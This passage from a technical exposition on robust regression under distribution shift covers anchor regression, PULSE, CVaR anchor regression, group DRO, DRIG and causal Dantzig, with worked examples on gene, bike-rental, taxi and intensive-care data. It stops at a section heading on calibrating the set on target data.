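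Econometricians used K-class estimators to estimate causal coefficients, which requires κ to approach 1 as the sample grows. An estimator with κ fixed at 0.8 is biased by that standard, but it is useful for prediction because, through its connection to anchor regression, it minimises the worst-case risk over bounded shifts. Jakobsen and Peters extended this guarantee to predictors that include some of the anchors as covariates, such as the year of measurement. The guarantee holds only for a κ fixed in advance, so it does not cover the Fuller estimator, a popular K-class estimator that computes κ from the data.

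### PULSE: choosing the weight by a test

Jakobsen and Peters also propose a rule for choosing the weight, called PULSE (p-uncorrelated least squares estimator). Among all coefficient vectors whose prediction errors pass a test of being uncorrelated with the anchors, PULSE picks the one with the smallest training error. The test statistic is

T(b) = n × (sum of squared projected residuals) / (sum of squared errors)

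where n is the number of observations. A vector b passes at the 5% level if T(b) is at most the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per anchor, which is 3.84 for a single anchor. The set of vectors that pass can have an awkward, non-convex shape. Jakobsen and Peters proved that the solution nevertheless lies on the anchor regression path, where T falls steadily as γ rises. A binary search therefore finds the smallest γ that passes.

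Two outcomes need a warning. Least squares may already pass the test, in which case PULSE returns it unchanged. With more anchors than covariates, even two-stage least squares may fail the test. The linear model may then be wrong, and the analyst has to use another estimator.

PULSE chooses γ using a test for correlation, not the size of the expected shifts. If the sample moments in the gene system equal their true values, PULSE returns least squares for 30 samples, γ ≈ 3.2 for 100 samples and γ ≈ 44 for 10,000, although the shifts are the same size in all three cases. γ grows because a larger sample gives the test more power, so it rejects smaller correlations. This makes PULSE converge to the causal coefficients when the anchors are valid instruments that identify them. For protection against shifts of a given size, γ should not depend on the sample size in this way.

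PULSE has a mixed record as an estimator of causal effects. Jakobsen and Peters simulated samples of 50 to 150 observations with one covariate and up to 30 instruments. When the instruments and the confounding were both weak, PULSE had a smaller mean squared error than two-stage least squares and the Fuller estimator, but a larger one than ordinary least squares. PULSE did better than ordinary least squares when the confounding was strong.

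They also reanalysed a well-known data set on 64 countries, which relates log GDP per head to protection against expropriation and uses the death rates of early European settlers as the instrument. In the basic model, least squares gives an effect of 0.52, PULSE 0.66, Fuller 0.86 and two-stage least squares 0.94. After adding latitude and indicators for the continents, least squares gives 0.40 and two-stage least squares 1.11, yet the test accepts least squares. With so few countries, passing the test is weak evidence that confounding is absent.

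### Choosing γ from the expected shifts

An analyst can use the worst-case guarantee to choose γ directly. If she expects future batch effects up to twice as large as the typical ones in her data, she sets γ = 2² = 4. This needs no tuning, but she must have some idea of how large future batch effects will be.

Londschien and colleagues predicted blood values of intensive-care patients in databases left out of training, and found that the best γ was about ten times smaller when λ was ten times larger. They know of no explanation for this. The theory that links γ to the size of the shift does not include λ, so a γ chosen from subject knowledge alone can be far off when the model also shrinks its coefficients.

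### The link to quantiles

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a second interpretation of γ, which requires no causal model. Suppose that X, Y and A are jointly normal with mean zero. For a given value of the anchors, the expected square of the prediction error r is

E[r² | A] = E[(r − P_A r)²] + (P_A r)²

The first term is the same for all values of A. The projected residual is normal with mean zero, so its square is E[(P_A r)²] times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The α-quantile of the conditional error is therefore

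E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ E[(P_A r)²], where γ is the α-quantile of that chi-squared variable

This is the anchor objective. Minimising the 90% quantile requires γ = 2.71, and minimising the 95% quantile requires γ = 3.84. Least squares, with γ = 1, minimises the 68% quantile. The earlier examples used γ = 5, which corresponds to about the 97.5% quantile.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also prove a version for environments. It assumes that environments differ only in their means and that the shifts of all environments, including the new one, come from the same normal distribution. A γ of 3.84 then protects against a new environment whose shift is unusually large compared with past shifts, but not against a general increase in the size of shifts.

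The quantile formula can give the wrong slope when the normality assumption fails. In the gene system, the two batches have equal errors at every slope, so all quantiles of the error given the batch are equal, and least squares, with a slope of 1.67, minimises them all. The formula for the 95% quantile would give 1.34.

### Holding out whole anchor levels

Because real data are rarely normal, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation rather than from the formula. The analyst first picks a quantile, say 90%. She splits the data so that each level of the anchor, such as a day or a hospital, falls entirely in either the training or the test set. For each candidate γ, she fits the model on the training set, computes the mean squared error for each test level and takes the 90% quantile of these errors. She averages the quantiles over several splits and chooses the γ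 with the smallest average.

Each hospital's rows must stay on the same side of the split. If she split rows at random, every hospital would appear on both sides with the same shift, and the procedure would favor a γ suited to hospitals the model has already seen.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tried this on 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They predicted the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, after removing the effects of weekdays, working days and holidays. They used the date as the anchor, with one level per day, because rentals fluctuate strongly between days for reasons other than the weather. They split the data into five consecutive blocks and tested on each one after training on the other four.

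For the 90% quantile of the daily error, γ ≈ 2 was best and lowered the error by about 10% compared with least squares. For the 5% quantile, which describes the easiest days, the best value was about 0.35. The formula that assumes normality would give 2.71 and 0.004, so it correctly gives a larger γ for the higher quantile, but its value for the 5% quantile is far too small. The 10% reduction is probably a little optimistic, since Rothenhäusler and colleagues chose the best γ on the same blocks they used to measure the reduction. As γ rose, the errors on easy days increased only slightly.

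Cross-validation of this kind can only prepare a model for shifts like those between the training environments. Londschien and colleagues left out one intensive-care database at a time and chose the γ that minimised the average error on the left-out database, which was typically between 1 and 4. They consider this reasonable for the six similar databases used for training, but too small for three very different ones, including one from a children's hospital in China. Minimising the worst error instead of the average would not necessarily help, because the noisiest hospitals would dominate the choice, as they do in group DRO. If some data from the new hospital are available, the analyst can use them to tune γ.

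### What small groups do to the estimate

The penalty depends on the mean error in each environment, and a mean over few observations is noisy. If an environment has n_e observations, true mean error μ and error variance σ², the square of its sample mean has expectation μ² + σ²/n_e. Londschien points out that this bias limits how much a large penalty can achieve. When all environments have the same size, the expected sample objective is proportional to the true one with γ replaced by

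γ_eff = γ / (1 + (γ − 1)/n_e)

With ten observations per environment, γ = 5 acts like 3.6 and γ = 100 like 9.2, and the effective value stays below 10 however large γ is. The bike data have about 24 counts per day, so the effective value for γ = 2 is only slightly below 2. If every observation is its own environment (n_e = 1), the projection changes nothing and anchor regression is least squares for every γ. Finer environment labels may record more kinds of shift, but they also lower the limit on the effective γ.

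One can subtract an estimate of the bias, σ̂²/(n_e − 1), from each squared mean. Londschien notes that the objective is then no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum.

Group size also governs the error bound that Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved for the lasso version. They give every anchor level equal weight, since otherwise a few large levels can dominate the penalty. If the best coefficient vector has s nonzero entries among d covariates, the worst-case risk of the fitted model exceeds the best possible one by an amount of order

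s (log d + log k) / n_min

where k is the number of levels and n_min the number of observations in the smallest. The result assumes normal noise and covariates that are not too strongly correlated. For the ordinary lasso, the corresponding rate is s log d / n, with the full sample size n. Take 10,000 patients from 20 hospitals. With 500 patients in each hospital, n_min is a twentieth of n. If one of the hospitals contributed only 20 patients, n_min would be 500 times smaller than n. This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be much lower, but it is a reason to merge or drop tiny groups before fitting.

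### Anchor stability as a diagnostic

Fitting the whole path from γ = 0 to very large γ takes little computation, and it lets the analyst compare the two ends. At γ = 0 she adjusts for the anchor as if it were a confounder, and at very large γ she uses it as an instrument. Often she does not know which is right, but she does not have to decide if the coefficients are anchor-stable, meaning the same at both ends.

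Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, under the conditions in the previous section, anchor stability also rules out hidden confounders, which are unobserved variables that influence both a covariate and the outcome. With a single anchor that acts on a single covariate, and a nonzero coefficient, the two ends agree only if the anchor influences X, X influences Y and there are no other arrows. In the gene system the ends are 2 and 1, so at least one of the two readings is wrong. The analyst cannot tell from the gap alone whether a hidden confounder or a direct effect of the batch on Y is responsible.

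In a sample, she also has to ask whether she could have detected a gap between the slopes at the two ends. With 1,000 observations, the slope at the instrumental end has a standard error of 0.07, so a difference of 1 is easy to detect. If the batches shifted X by only ±0.1 instead of ±1, the population slopes at the two ends would still be 2 and 1, but the standard error would be about 0.7, and the estimates could easily agree by chance. Weak anchors make coefficients look stable for the same reason that they let least squares pass the PULSE test.

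Rothenhäusler and colleagues used stability to look for associations between genes that hold in more than one tissue. Their data came from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx), which measured the activity of 12,948 genes in tissue from 714 deceased donors. They kept the 13 tissues with more than 300 samples and picked 200 target genes at random. In each tissue, they predicted each target from all other genes. The anchors were the donor's sex, the genotyping platform, principal components of the genotype, and PEER factors, which are statistical estimates of hidden sources of variation in gene activity.

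They compared two ways of ranking the predictor genes. The first used the size of the lasso coefficient after partialling out the anchors. The second used the coefficient's smallest size between γ = 0 and γ = 1, so a gene ranked high only if its coefficient stayed away from zero over that range. For each list length up to 20, they counted how many top genes two tissues shared. Both rankings did better than chance, and the ranking by stability replicated better than the other.

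The test uses a weak form of stability, because the range from 0 to 1 stops at ordinary least squares and does not extend to the instrumental-variables end. The PEER factors are also not proper anchors, since they are computed partly from the gene activities. The result therefore supports using stability to filter for associations that replicate, but gives little evidence about whether those associations are causal. The test also did not yield predictors that work across tissues. A lasso model explained on average 37% of the variance in new samples from the tissue it was fitted on, but in other tissues it did slightly worse than predicting the mean.

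## Rare large shifts and the average over the worst environments

The penalty weight γ scales the robustness set of anchor regression by the same factor in every direction. The average squared shift in the training data determines the set's shape, and a large shift in only a few environments adds little to that average. To cover such a shift, an analyst has to raise γ until the set also contains shifts in other directions that are far larger than any in her data. Londschien proposes replacing the average over all environments with an average over the worst ones, and calls the method CVaR anchor regression.

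### A common small shift and a rare large one

Londschien's main example has two covariates and two hidden confounders:

- X₁ = δ₁ + H₁ + ε₁
- X₂ = δ₂ + H₂ + ε₂
- Y = H₁ + H₂ + ε_Y

ε₁, ε₂ and the confounders each have variance 1. In the common environments, which hold 90% of the data, the shift (δ₁, δ₂) is (1, 0) or (−1, 0) and ε_Y has variance 2. In the rare environments, which hold the other 10%, the shift is (0, 3) or (0, −3) and ε_Y has variance 1.

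The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the first direction and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 in the second. The robustness set of anchor regression is therefore a disc of radius √(0.9γ). It contains the rare shift only if γ is at least 10. It then also contains (3, 0), which is three times as large as any training shift in that direction. The covariates have no effect on Y, so both causal coefficients are 0. Going from least squares to anchor regression with γ = 10 shrinks both slopes from 0.34 to 0.09, although only the second covariate ever shifts by 3.

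### Averaging over the tail

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a quantity is its average over the worst fraction α of cases. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), showed how to choose a portfolio that minimises it. For environments with shares w_e of the data and values z_e,

CVaR_α(z) = max over q of Σ q_e z_e, where Σ q_e = 1 and 0 ≤ q_e ≤ w_e/α

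The maximum puts as much weight as it can on the largest values, but no environment's weight can exceed 1/α times its share.

Let μ_e(b) be the mean prediction error in environment e and σ_e²(b) the variance of the errors there. CVaR anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

Σ w_e σ_e²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μ_e(b)²)

With α = 1 this is ordinary anchor regression. In the example, the least-squares slopes give a squared mean error of 0.12 in the common environments and 1.07 in the rare ones. The ordinary average is 0.21. The tail average is 0.59 for α = 0.2. For α = 0.1 it is 1.07, so the rare environments determine the whole penalty.

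### The exact robustness set

Each choice of weights q gives its own average squared shift and so its own ellipsoid. The proof for ordinary anchor regression applies to each ellipsoid separately and gives a worst-case risk of Σ w_e σ_e²(b) + γ Σ q_e μ_e(b)². The largest of these values over all permitted q is the new objective. This proves Londschien's theorem that, for every b, the objective equals the worst-case risk over the union of these ellipsoids. The union contains the ordinary ellipsoid for the same γ and lies inside the ordinary ellipsoid for γ/α.

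If α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, every set of weights is allowed, and the union is the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by √γ. This is because the largest square of any weighted sum of the shift's components over the union is γ times its largest square among the training shifts, and this property defines the scaled hull. If γ ≥ 1, the union contains every training shift.

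In the example, α = 0.1 is small enough for the set to reach the rare shift, because opposite shifts have the same squares. For γ = 1 the set is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±3). Its area is 6, compared with about 28 for the disc that ordinary anchor regression needs. With larger tail fractions, the set does not reach the rare shift. At γ = 1 it extends to only 2.12 in the second direction for α = 0.2 and 1.34 for α = 0.5.

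The model's equations give each method's errors. The last column combines the rare shift with the higher noise of the common environments, a combination that never occurs in training.

| Method | Slopes | Common environments | Rare environments | Rare shift, higher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 | 4.17 |
| Group DRO | 0.34, 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 | 4.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 | 3.74 |
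| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 | 3.45 |
| Causal coefficients | 0, 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

CVaR anchor regression has a smaller error than anchor regression with γ = 10 in both kinds of environment. Changing γ would not eliminate the difference, because the lowest error ordinary anchor regression can reach in the rare environments is 2.69, at γ = 5. CVaR anchor regression does better because it can shrink the second slope while leaving the first one large.

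The smaller set also protects against fewer shifts. A new environment with both shifts at once, (1, 3), lies well outside the diamond. At the average noise level, CVaR anchor regression has an error of 3.86 there, compared with 3.70 for anchor regression with γ = 10.

As with ordinary anchor regression, the guarantee uses noise averaged over all environments. The error in the common environments is 3.45, which exceeds the worst-case risk of 3.35 over the diamond because the noise variance is 2 in those environments and 1.9 on average.

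### Why not reweight the total error?

Group DRO, which minimises the largest error of any training group, barely changes the least-squares slopes in this example. The total error in an environment is μ_e(b)² + σ_e²(b). At the least-squares slopes, the squared mean error is 0.95 higher in the rare environments, but the noise variance is 1 higher in the common ones. The totals are almost equal, so group DRO puts little extra weight on the rare environments. Taking the CVaR of the total errors with α = 0.1 gives the same slopes.

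If ε_Y had variance 1.9 everywhere, group DRO would return 0.41 and 0.14, the same slopes as CVaR anchor regression. Londschien proves the general result that when the noise has the same covariance matrix in all environments, minimising the CVaR of the total errors is the same as CVaR anchor regression with γ = 1.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) had already described this sensitivity to noise in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, using a small example. One distribution always produces 0.1, the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the only permitted predictions are 0.3 and 0.6. The prediction 0.6 has the lower worst-case squared error, 0.26 compared with 0.29, so DRO picks it. But predicting 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the error on the noisy distribution by only 0.03 and raises it on the noiseless one by 0.21.

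Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, consider a target population whose outcomes follow an unknown mixture of several sources. With two sources, the minimax predictor for squared error is a weighted average of the two regression functions. Minimising their objective gives the first source the weight

1/2 + (σ₁² − σ₂²)/(2D)

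cut off at 0 and 1, where σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise variances and D is the mean squared difference between the two functions. (The printed corollary omits the 2 in front of D.) If D = 1 and the first source's noise variance is higher by 1, the predictor is simply the noisier source's regression function.

The usual remedy is to compare each error with a reference value for the same environment:

- Agarwal and Zhang subtract the error of the best predictor for that distribution, which leaves the regret.
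- Wang and colleagues subtract the mean square of Y, so that their method maximises the smallest explained variance.
- Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, subtract an estimate of how hard each topic is to predict. Without this correction, the tail average made their models concentrate almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories.

Agarwal and Zhang also show that choosing a predictor by its regret can give a bad result. In one of their examples, this method selects a predictor with an error of 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.9 on the second. It rejects one whose error is only slightly higher on the first distribution and is 0.4 on the second.

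Londschien also objects that reference values remove only noise that is the same for every predictor, such as extra variance in Y. If a covariate is noisier in some environments, the error variance depends on that covariate's coefficient, so no fixed reference removes it. In Londschien's second example, Y influences both covariates, 10% of the environments have a much noisier second covariate, and another 10% have a large shift in the first. Taking the CVaR of the total errors did worse than ordinary anchor regression because it put weight on the noisy environments instead of the shifted ones.

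There is a good case for using total error when the noise itself changes. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) minimise a quantile of the total errors across environments. They analyse a system in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. If the noise in Y varies between environments, the error of the causal predictor has no upper limit, whereas using X₂ itself as the prediction gives the same error everywhere. A criterion based on total errors can find that stable predictor, but CVaR anchor regression cannot. Every mean error in this system is zero, so the penalty vanishes and the method returns least squares for every γ and α.

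### When the tail average gains nothing

Suppose the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, which means that all weighted sums of their components follow the same distribution up to scale. The tail average of the squared mean errors is then a constant c_α times their ordinary average, whatever b is. CVaR anchor regression with penalty weight γ therefore has the same population coefficients as ordinary anchor regression with weight γc_α. For normal shifts and α = 0.1, c_α is about 4.4.

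The same holds if all shifts lie along one line and the data are centred. In the gene system of the earlier sections, where the batch shifts X by ±1, c_α is 1 and the tail fraction makes no difference. When the linear model is correct, the method can improve on a well-chosen γ only if shifts occur in at least two directions and their distribution is not elliptical.

The tail average makes the estimate more variable. Londschien derives a formula for the large-sample variance in a model with one covariate and a normal anchor. With γ = 1 and n observations, the variance is 0.56/n for α = 1 and 0.87/n for α = 0.1. Nearly all of this increase comes from the stronger effective penalty, since ordinary anchor regression with the same effective penalty, γ = 4.4, has a variance of 0.86/n. With elliptical shifts and γc_α held fixed, the tail version therefore adds very little variance, at least down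 to α = 0.1.

### A wrong model and finite samples

The tail average can also help when the linear model is wrong. In Londschien's third example, X = δ + ε_X and Y = 0.1X³ + ε_Y, with shifts δ spread evenly between 0 and 4. The fitted model is a straight line with an intercept, which fits badly at the ends of the range even though there is no confounder. Least squares has an error of about 5.3 at δ = 0 and 18.0 at δ = 4. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, these fall to about 5.0 and 16.5, but the errors in the middle of the range increase. The robustness theorem does not apply here because the true relationship is not linear.

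Londschien also simulated all three examples 500 times at each of several sample sizes. The two-direction example had four environments and between 100 and 10,000 observations. The other two had ten observations per environment and between 10 and 1,000 environments. From 1,000 observations upward, a smaller α lowered both the median and the 90th percentile of the test error in every example, whether γ was fixed at 1 or γc_α was held constant. Below 1,000 observations, a smaller α sometimes raised the error, but only in the example with the noisy covariate.

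### Fitting the model

The maximum over q is awkward for standard solvers. Rockafellar and Uryasev's representation turns it into a minimum over one extra number t:

CVaR_α(z) = min over t of t + (1/α) × average of max(z − t, 0)

At the minimum, t is the cutoff above which values count as part of the tail. For a linear model, the objective is jointly convex in b and t, but max(z − t, 0) has a kink. Londschien replaces this term with the smooth function τ log(1 + exp((z − t)/τ)) and lowers τ towards zero during the fit. Soma and Yoshida (2020) used a similar smoothing in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* and proved error bounds for stochastic gradient descent that shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

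Three practical problems are worse than in ordinary anchor regression:

- **Small environments.** As in ordinary anchor regression, the squared sample means are biased upwards, most of all in small or noisy environments. The tail average picks out the largest values, so it may select an environment only because it is small or noisy, which brings back some of the sensitivity to noise that the method should avoid.
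- **The intercept.** Centring the data first and fitting the intercept under the penalty no longer give the same answer. Suppose there are no covariates and Y is 0 in three quarters of the data and 1 in the rest. With α = 1/4, centring predicts 1/4, and the penalised intercept is 1/2. Londschien's software uses the penalised version.
- **Confidence intervals.** Londschien's proof that the estimate is approximately normal requires, for a finite number of environments, that no two have the same squared mean error. Londschien calls ties at the cutoff contrived, but minimising a maximum tends to create them. In the two-direction example, the solution makes the squared mean errors of the common and rare environments exactly equal, at 0.17.

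### The New York taxi test

Londschien tested the method on yellow taxi trips in New York City. The outcome was the logarithm of the total amount paid. The covariates included trip distance and duration, passenger count, pickup hour, weekday and payment type. The training data were 6,033,360 trips from July 2019, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

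The three kinds of model were a linear model, boosted decision trees, and a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units. Each training batch for the network contained 32 trips from every zone, so that Londschien could estimate each zone's mean error from the batch. He corrected the squares of these estimates for bias.

In all three, lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst 10% of zones, weighted by trips, while the mean error stayed about the same. When Londschien ranked the zones by error, the improvement covered roughly the worst fifth. Londschien plots these results but does not state the size of the gains.

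The test supports the idea that real shifts between environments can be far enough from elliptical for the tail average to help. However, it covers only one city and one test month, and it compares against least squares and ordinary anchor regression but not group DRO. Londschien also matched the models by their mean error in April 2020, which an analyst choosing α and γ in July 2019 could not have done.

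## Shifts in variance as well as in mean

Anchor regression and its tail-average version both penalise the mean error in each environment. But a disturbance can also change the variances and covariances of the variables without changing their means. Suppose neither batch in the gene system shifts the mean of X, but one adds noise of variance 2 to X, perhaps from a badly mixed reagent. Every slope then has a mean error of zero in both batches, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression returns the least-squares slope, 5/3, for every γ.

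The data still show that this slope is fragile, because its mean squared error rises from 3.22 in the quiet batch to 4.11 in the noisy one, while the causal slope's error is 5 in both. Shen and colleagues use such differences in a method called DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients).

### The objective

DRIG needs a reference environment, numbered 0, in which the system is least disturbed. Let R_e(b) be the mean squared error of the coefficients b in environment e, and let the weights ω_e add up to 1. They can be equal or proportional to the sample sizes. DRIG minimises

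R_0(b) + γ Σ ω_e (R_e(b) − R_0(b))

This is the reference risk plus γ times the average excess risk of the other environments. Minimizing it gives least squares on the reference environment alone when γ = 0, and on the pooled data when γ = 1. Setting γ above 1 extrapolates to stronger disturbances than those observed.

In the gene system with one noisy batch, the excess risk is 2(1 − b)² in that batch and zero in the other, so the average is (1 − b)². DRIG has the same objective here as anchor regression does when the batches shift X by ±1, and the same solution, b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ). This slope is 9/7 for γ = 5 and approaches the causal slope as γ grows.

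With a known reference environment there is a closed formula for the coefficients:

b = (E_0[XXᵀ] + γ Δ_XX)⁻¹ (E_0[XY] + γ Δ_XY)

Here Δ_XX and Δ_XY are the weighted average increases of E[XXᵀ] and E[XY] over their reference values. With normal noise and p covariates, the estimated coefficients are within a multiple of √(p/n_min) of the population ones, where n_min is the size of the smallest environment.

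### Which disturbances the guarantee covers

The model is (X, Y) = B (X, Y) + ε_e. The effects in B are the same in all environments, but the noise ε_e may have any mean, variances and covariances. Hidden confounders appear only as correlations between the noise terms. Let S_e = E[ε_e ε_eᵀ], which includes the squared means.

As in the proof for anchor regression, the prediction error is a fixed linear function of the noise, r = wᵀε_e, so R_e(b) = wᵀS_e w. The DRIG objective is therefore wᵀKw, with

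K = S_0 + γ Σ ω_e (S_e − S_0)

If the noise in a new environment is u, the squared error there is wᵀE[uuᵀ]w. This is at most wᵀKw whenever E[uuᵀ] ⪯ K, and noise with E[uuᵀ] = K reaches the bound. So for every b, the objective is the worst-case risk over all noise distributions with E[uuᵀ] ⪯ K.

Anchor regression bounds a shift added to noise with a fixed covariance matrix. Here the bound applies to the whole noise vector, so the noise itself may change in the ways it changed during training. For example, with two equally weighted environments and γ = 2, the matrix K equals S_1, and the guarantee covers the disturbed training environment exactly.

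### The need for a least-disturbed environment

The proof requires S_0 ⪯ S_e for every environment e. Otherwise K can have negative eigenvalues, in which case no noise distribution matches it. Unlike most assumptions about hidden variables, this condition can be checked from data. Since (X, Y) = (I − B)⁻¹ε_e in every environment, S_0 ⪯ S_e holds exactly when the second-moment matrices of the observed (X, Y) have the same ordering. An analyst can subtract the observed matrix for environment 0 from the one for e and look for clearly negative eigenvalues.

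In the 2023 version of the DRIG paper, the analyst chooses the reference environment, and Shen and colleagues require only that its disturbances be no larger than the weighted average. The later version instead uses the environment with the smallest error at the given b. The two versions agree if one environment is the least disturbed in every direction.

If there is no such environment, DRIG can fail to protect at all. Take two genes that share a hidden confounder with the outcome but do not affect it:

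- X₁ = H + ε₁
- X₂ = H + ε₂
- Y = H + ε_Y

All terms have variance 1. One environment adds noise of variance 1 to X₁, and the other adds noise of the same variance to X₂. Pooled least squares gives both genes a slope of 2/7, about 0.29, and has the same error in both environments. With two equally weighted environments, the later version of DRIG minimizes the average error plus (γ − 1)/2 times the absolute difference between the two errors. That difference is zero for the pooled solution, so DRIG returns 0.29 for every γ ≥ 1, although disturbances in both genes are visible in the data.

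Shen and colleagues prove weaker results for such cases. An exact guarantee is still possible if a group of mildly disturbed environments lies below all the others and some further conditions hold. These conditions held in 3,480 of 10,000 randomly generated cases with two mild environments, one strong one and no reference. More generally, the DRIG objective lies between the worst-case risk over a smaller set and the worst-case risk over a larger one. The gap is proportional to γ and is small when the mildest environments are similar. The condition also failed in their intensive-care data, but DRIG still predicted better there than pooled least squares.

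### When DRIG is anchor regression

Suppose the environments differ only in their means and the reference environment has mean zero. The excess risk of environment e is then the square of its mean error, and DRIG has the same objective as anchor regression with the environment labels as anchors. If the disturbances also add variance, DRIG multiplies that variance by γ, whereas anchor regression only averages it. For γ ≥ 1, the DRIG set then contains the anchor regression set.

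DRIG depends on the reference environment having zero mean. In the original gene system, the batches shift X by +1 and −1, so the second moments are equal and every slope has the same error in both. DRIG then returns 5/3 for every γ, while anchor regression responds to the shifts. The 2023 version avoids this by subtracting the reference environment's mean from all the data. With one batch as the reference, the other is shifted by 2, and DRIG gives b = 1 + 1/(1 + γ). The guarantee then covers shifts up to √(2γ) from the mean of the reference batch.

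DRIG can also be combined with continuous anchors, such as the year of measurement. The combined objective has one penalty weight for the excess risk of the environments and another for the part of the error that the continuous anchors explain.

### An example with one covariate

Shen and colleagues compare the methods in a system with Y = 2X + ε_Y and X = ε_X. Both noise terms have variance 1, and their covariance of 0.5 represents a hidden confounder. A second environment, weighted equally with the first, adds a disturbance to X with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so its second moment is 0.5² + 1 = 1.25.

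If a disturbance of X has second moment m, the slope b has the error

1 − (b − 2) + (1 + m)(b − 2)²

The average second moment in training is 1.25/2 = 0.625. DRIG multiplies it by γ, which gives the slope

b = 2 + 0.5/(1 + 0.625γ)

For γ = 5 this is 2.12, and the guarantee covers disturbances of X up to m = 5 × 0.625 = 3.125. Anchor regression multiplies only the squared mean by γ. With the same γ, its slope is 2.24 and its guarantee covers disturbances up to m = 0.5 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 1.125. The disturbed training environment has m = 1.25, so the guarantee does not cover even that environment.

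| Method | Slope | Error at m = 0 | m = 1.25 (training) | m = 3.125 (edge of the DRIG set) | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, reference only | 2.50 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.53 | 3.25 |
| Least squares, pooled | 2.31 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.73 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.37 |
| Group DRO | 2.22 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
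| Causal coefficient | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At the edge of its set, DRIG has an error of 0.939, compared with 0.993 for anchor regression, 1.083 for pooled least squares and 1 for the causal slope. Anchor regression has a smaller error than DRIG for disturbances below about m = 1.8. The anchor slope of 2.24 comes from centring the data on the reference environment. Centring on the overall mean, as in the earlier sections, gives 2.28.

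Part of the difference between the two methods at the same γ comes from the sizes of their sets. With γ = 21, anchor regression covers the same disturbances as DRIG with γ = 5 and returns the same slope. The methods differ more fundamentally when there are several covariates. With two environments, the means differ in only one direction, and a larger γ stretches the anchor regression set only in that direction. If the second environment adds independent noise to each of twenty genes, DRIG stretches its set in all twenty directions. If the means are equal, no value of γ helps anchor regression, even with one covariate. Real interventions seem to change variances too, since DRIG had a lower worst-case error than anchor regression on single-cell data.

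### Large γ and the causal coefficients

As γ grows, DRIG minimises the excess risk first and the reference risk second. At the minimum of the excess risk its gradient is zero, which for squared error means

Σ ω_e E_e[X r] = E_0[X r]

This condition, which Shen and colleagues call gradient invariance, requires the average product of covariates and prediction errors to be the same in the other environments as in the reference. In the gene system with one noisy batch, E_e[X r] = (1 − b) E_e[X²] + 2. Since E[X²] is 2 in the quiet batch and 4 in the noisy one, only b = 1 satisfies the condition. If many coefficient vectors satisfy it, DRIG converges to the one with the smallest error in the reference environment.

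Gradient invariance can still hold when there are hidden confounders H, whereas the older criterion, that the conditional distribution of Y given its causes stays the same, fails because disturbing X changes the distribution of H given X. The causal coefficients can satisfy gradient invariance even when Y is disturbed, for example if Y has no effect on the covariates and the disturbances of X and Y are on average no more strongly related than in the reference environment.

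Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, had already used this kind of invariance to estimate causal effects from two environments. Their estimator, which is the limit of DRIG for two environments, is

b = (E_1[XXᵀ] − E_0[XXᵀ])⁻¹ (E_1[XY] − E_0[XY])

It is the least-squares formula with each moment replaced by its difference between environments. In the gene system it gives (6 − 4)/(4 − 2) = 1. Two environments can be enough for any number of covariates if the added noise varies in every direction. Using environment labels as instruments requires more environments than covariates.

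The differences also cancel measurement error. If a laboratory measures X with an independent error of the same variance in both environments, E[X²] rises by the same amount in both. Ordinary regression would underestimate the causal effect here. However, causal Dantzig is unbiased only in large samples, and it becomes unstable when the two environments are similar because it then divides by a small number.

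An analyst with more than two environments can pool them into two groups. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that pooling may average out strong interventions. They suggest minimising the largest discrepancy between one environment and the average of the others.

Disturbances of Y or H can, however, move the limit away from the causal coefficients. Shen and colleagues derived the resulting bias. With one covariate that Y does not affect, it is

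E[δ_X δ_Y] / E[δ_X²]

in the case of an undisturbed reference and one other environment with disturbances δ_X and δ_Y. In their second example, the disturbance of X again has second moment 1.25, that of Y has 0.06 and their average product is 0.15. DRIG then tends to 2 + 0.15/1.25 = 2.12 instead of the causal 2. This is still the better predictor under large disturbances of the same kind. If they become s times as large in second moment, the disturbance adds 0.042s to the error of the slope 2.12 and 0.06s to that of the causal slope.

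The difference can be much larger when Y affects a covariate. In one system from the previous section, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and only the noise in Y varies. For this system, DRIG converges to the stable predictor, which is X₂ itself. That predictor gives no weight to X₁, the only cause of Y.

A disturbed confounder weakens the causal interpretation less if it spreads its influence over very many covariates. Under further conditions, Shen and colleagues bound the bias by a ratio that falls as the disturbances of the covariates grow relative to those of H and Y.

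### Calibrating the set on target data

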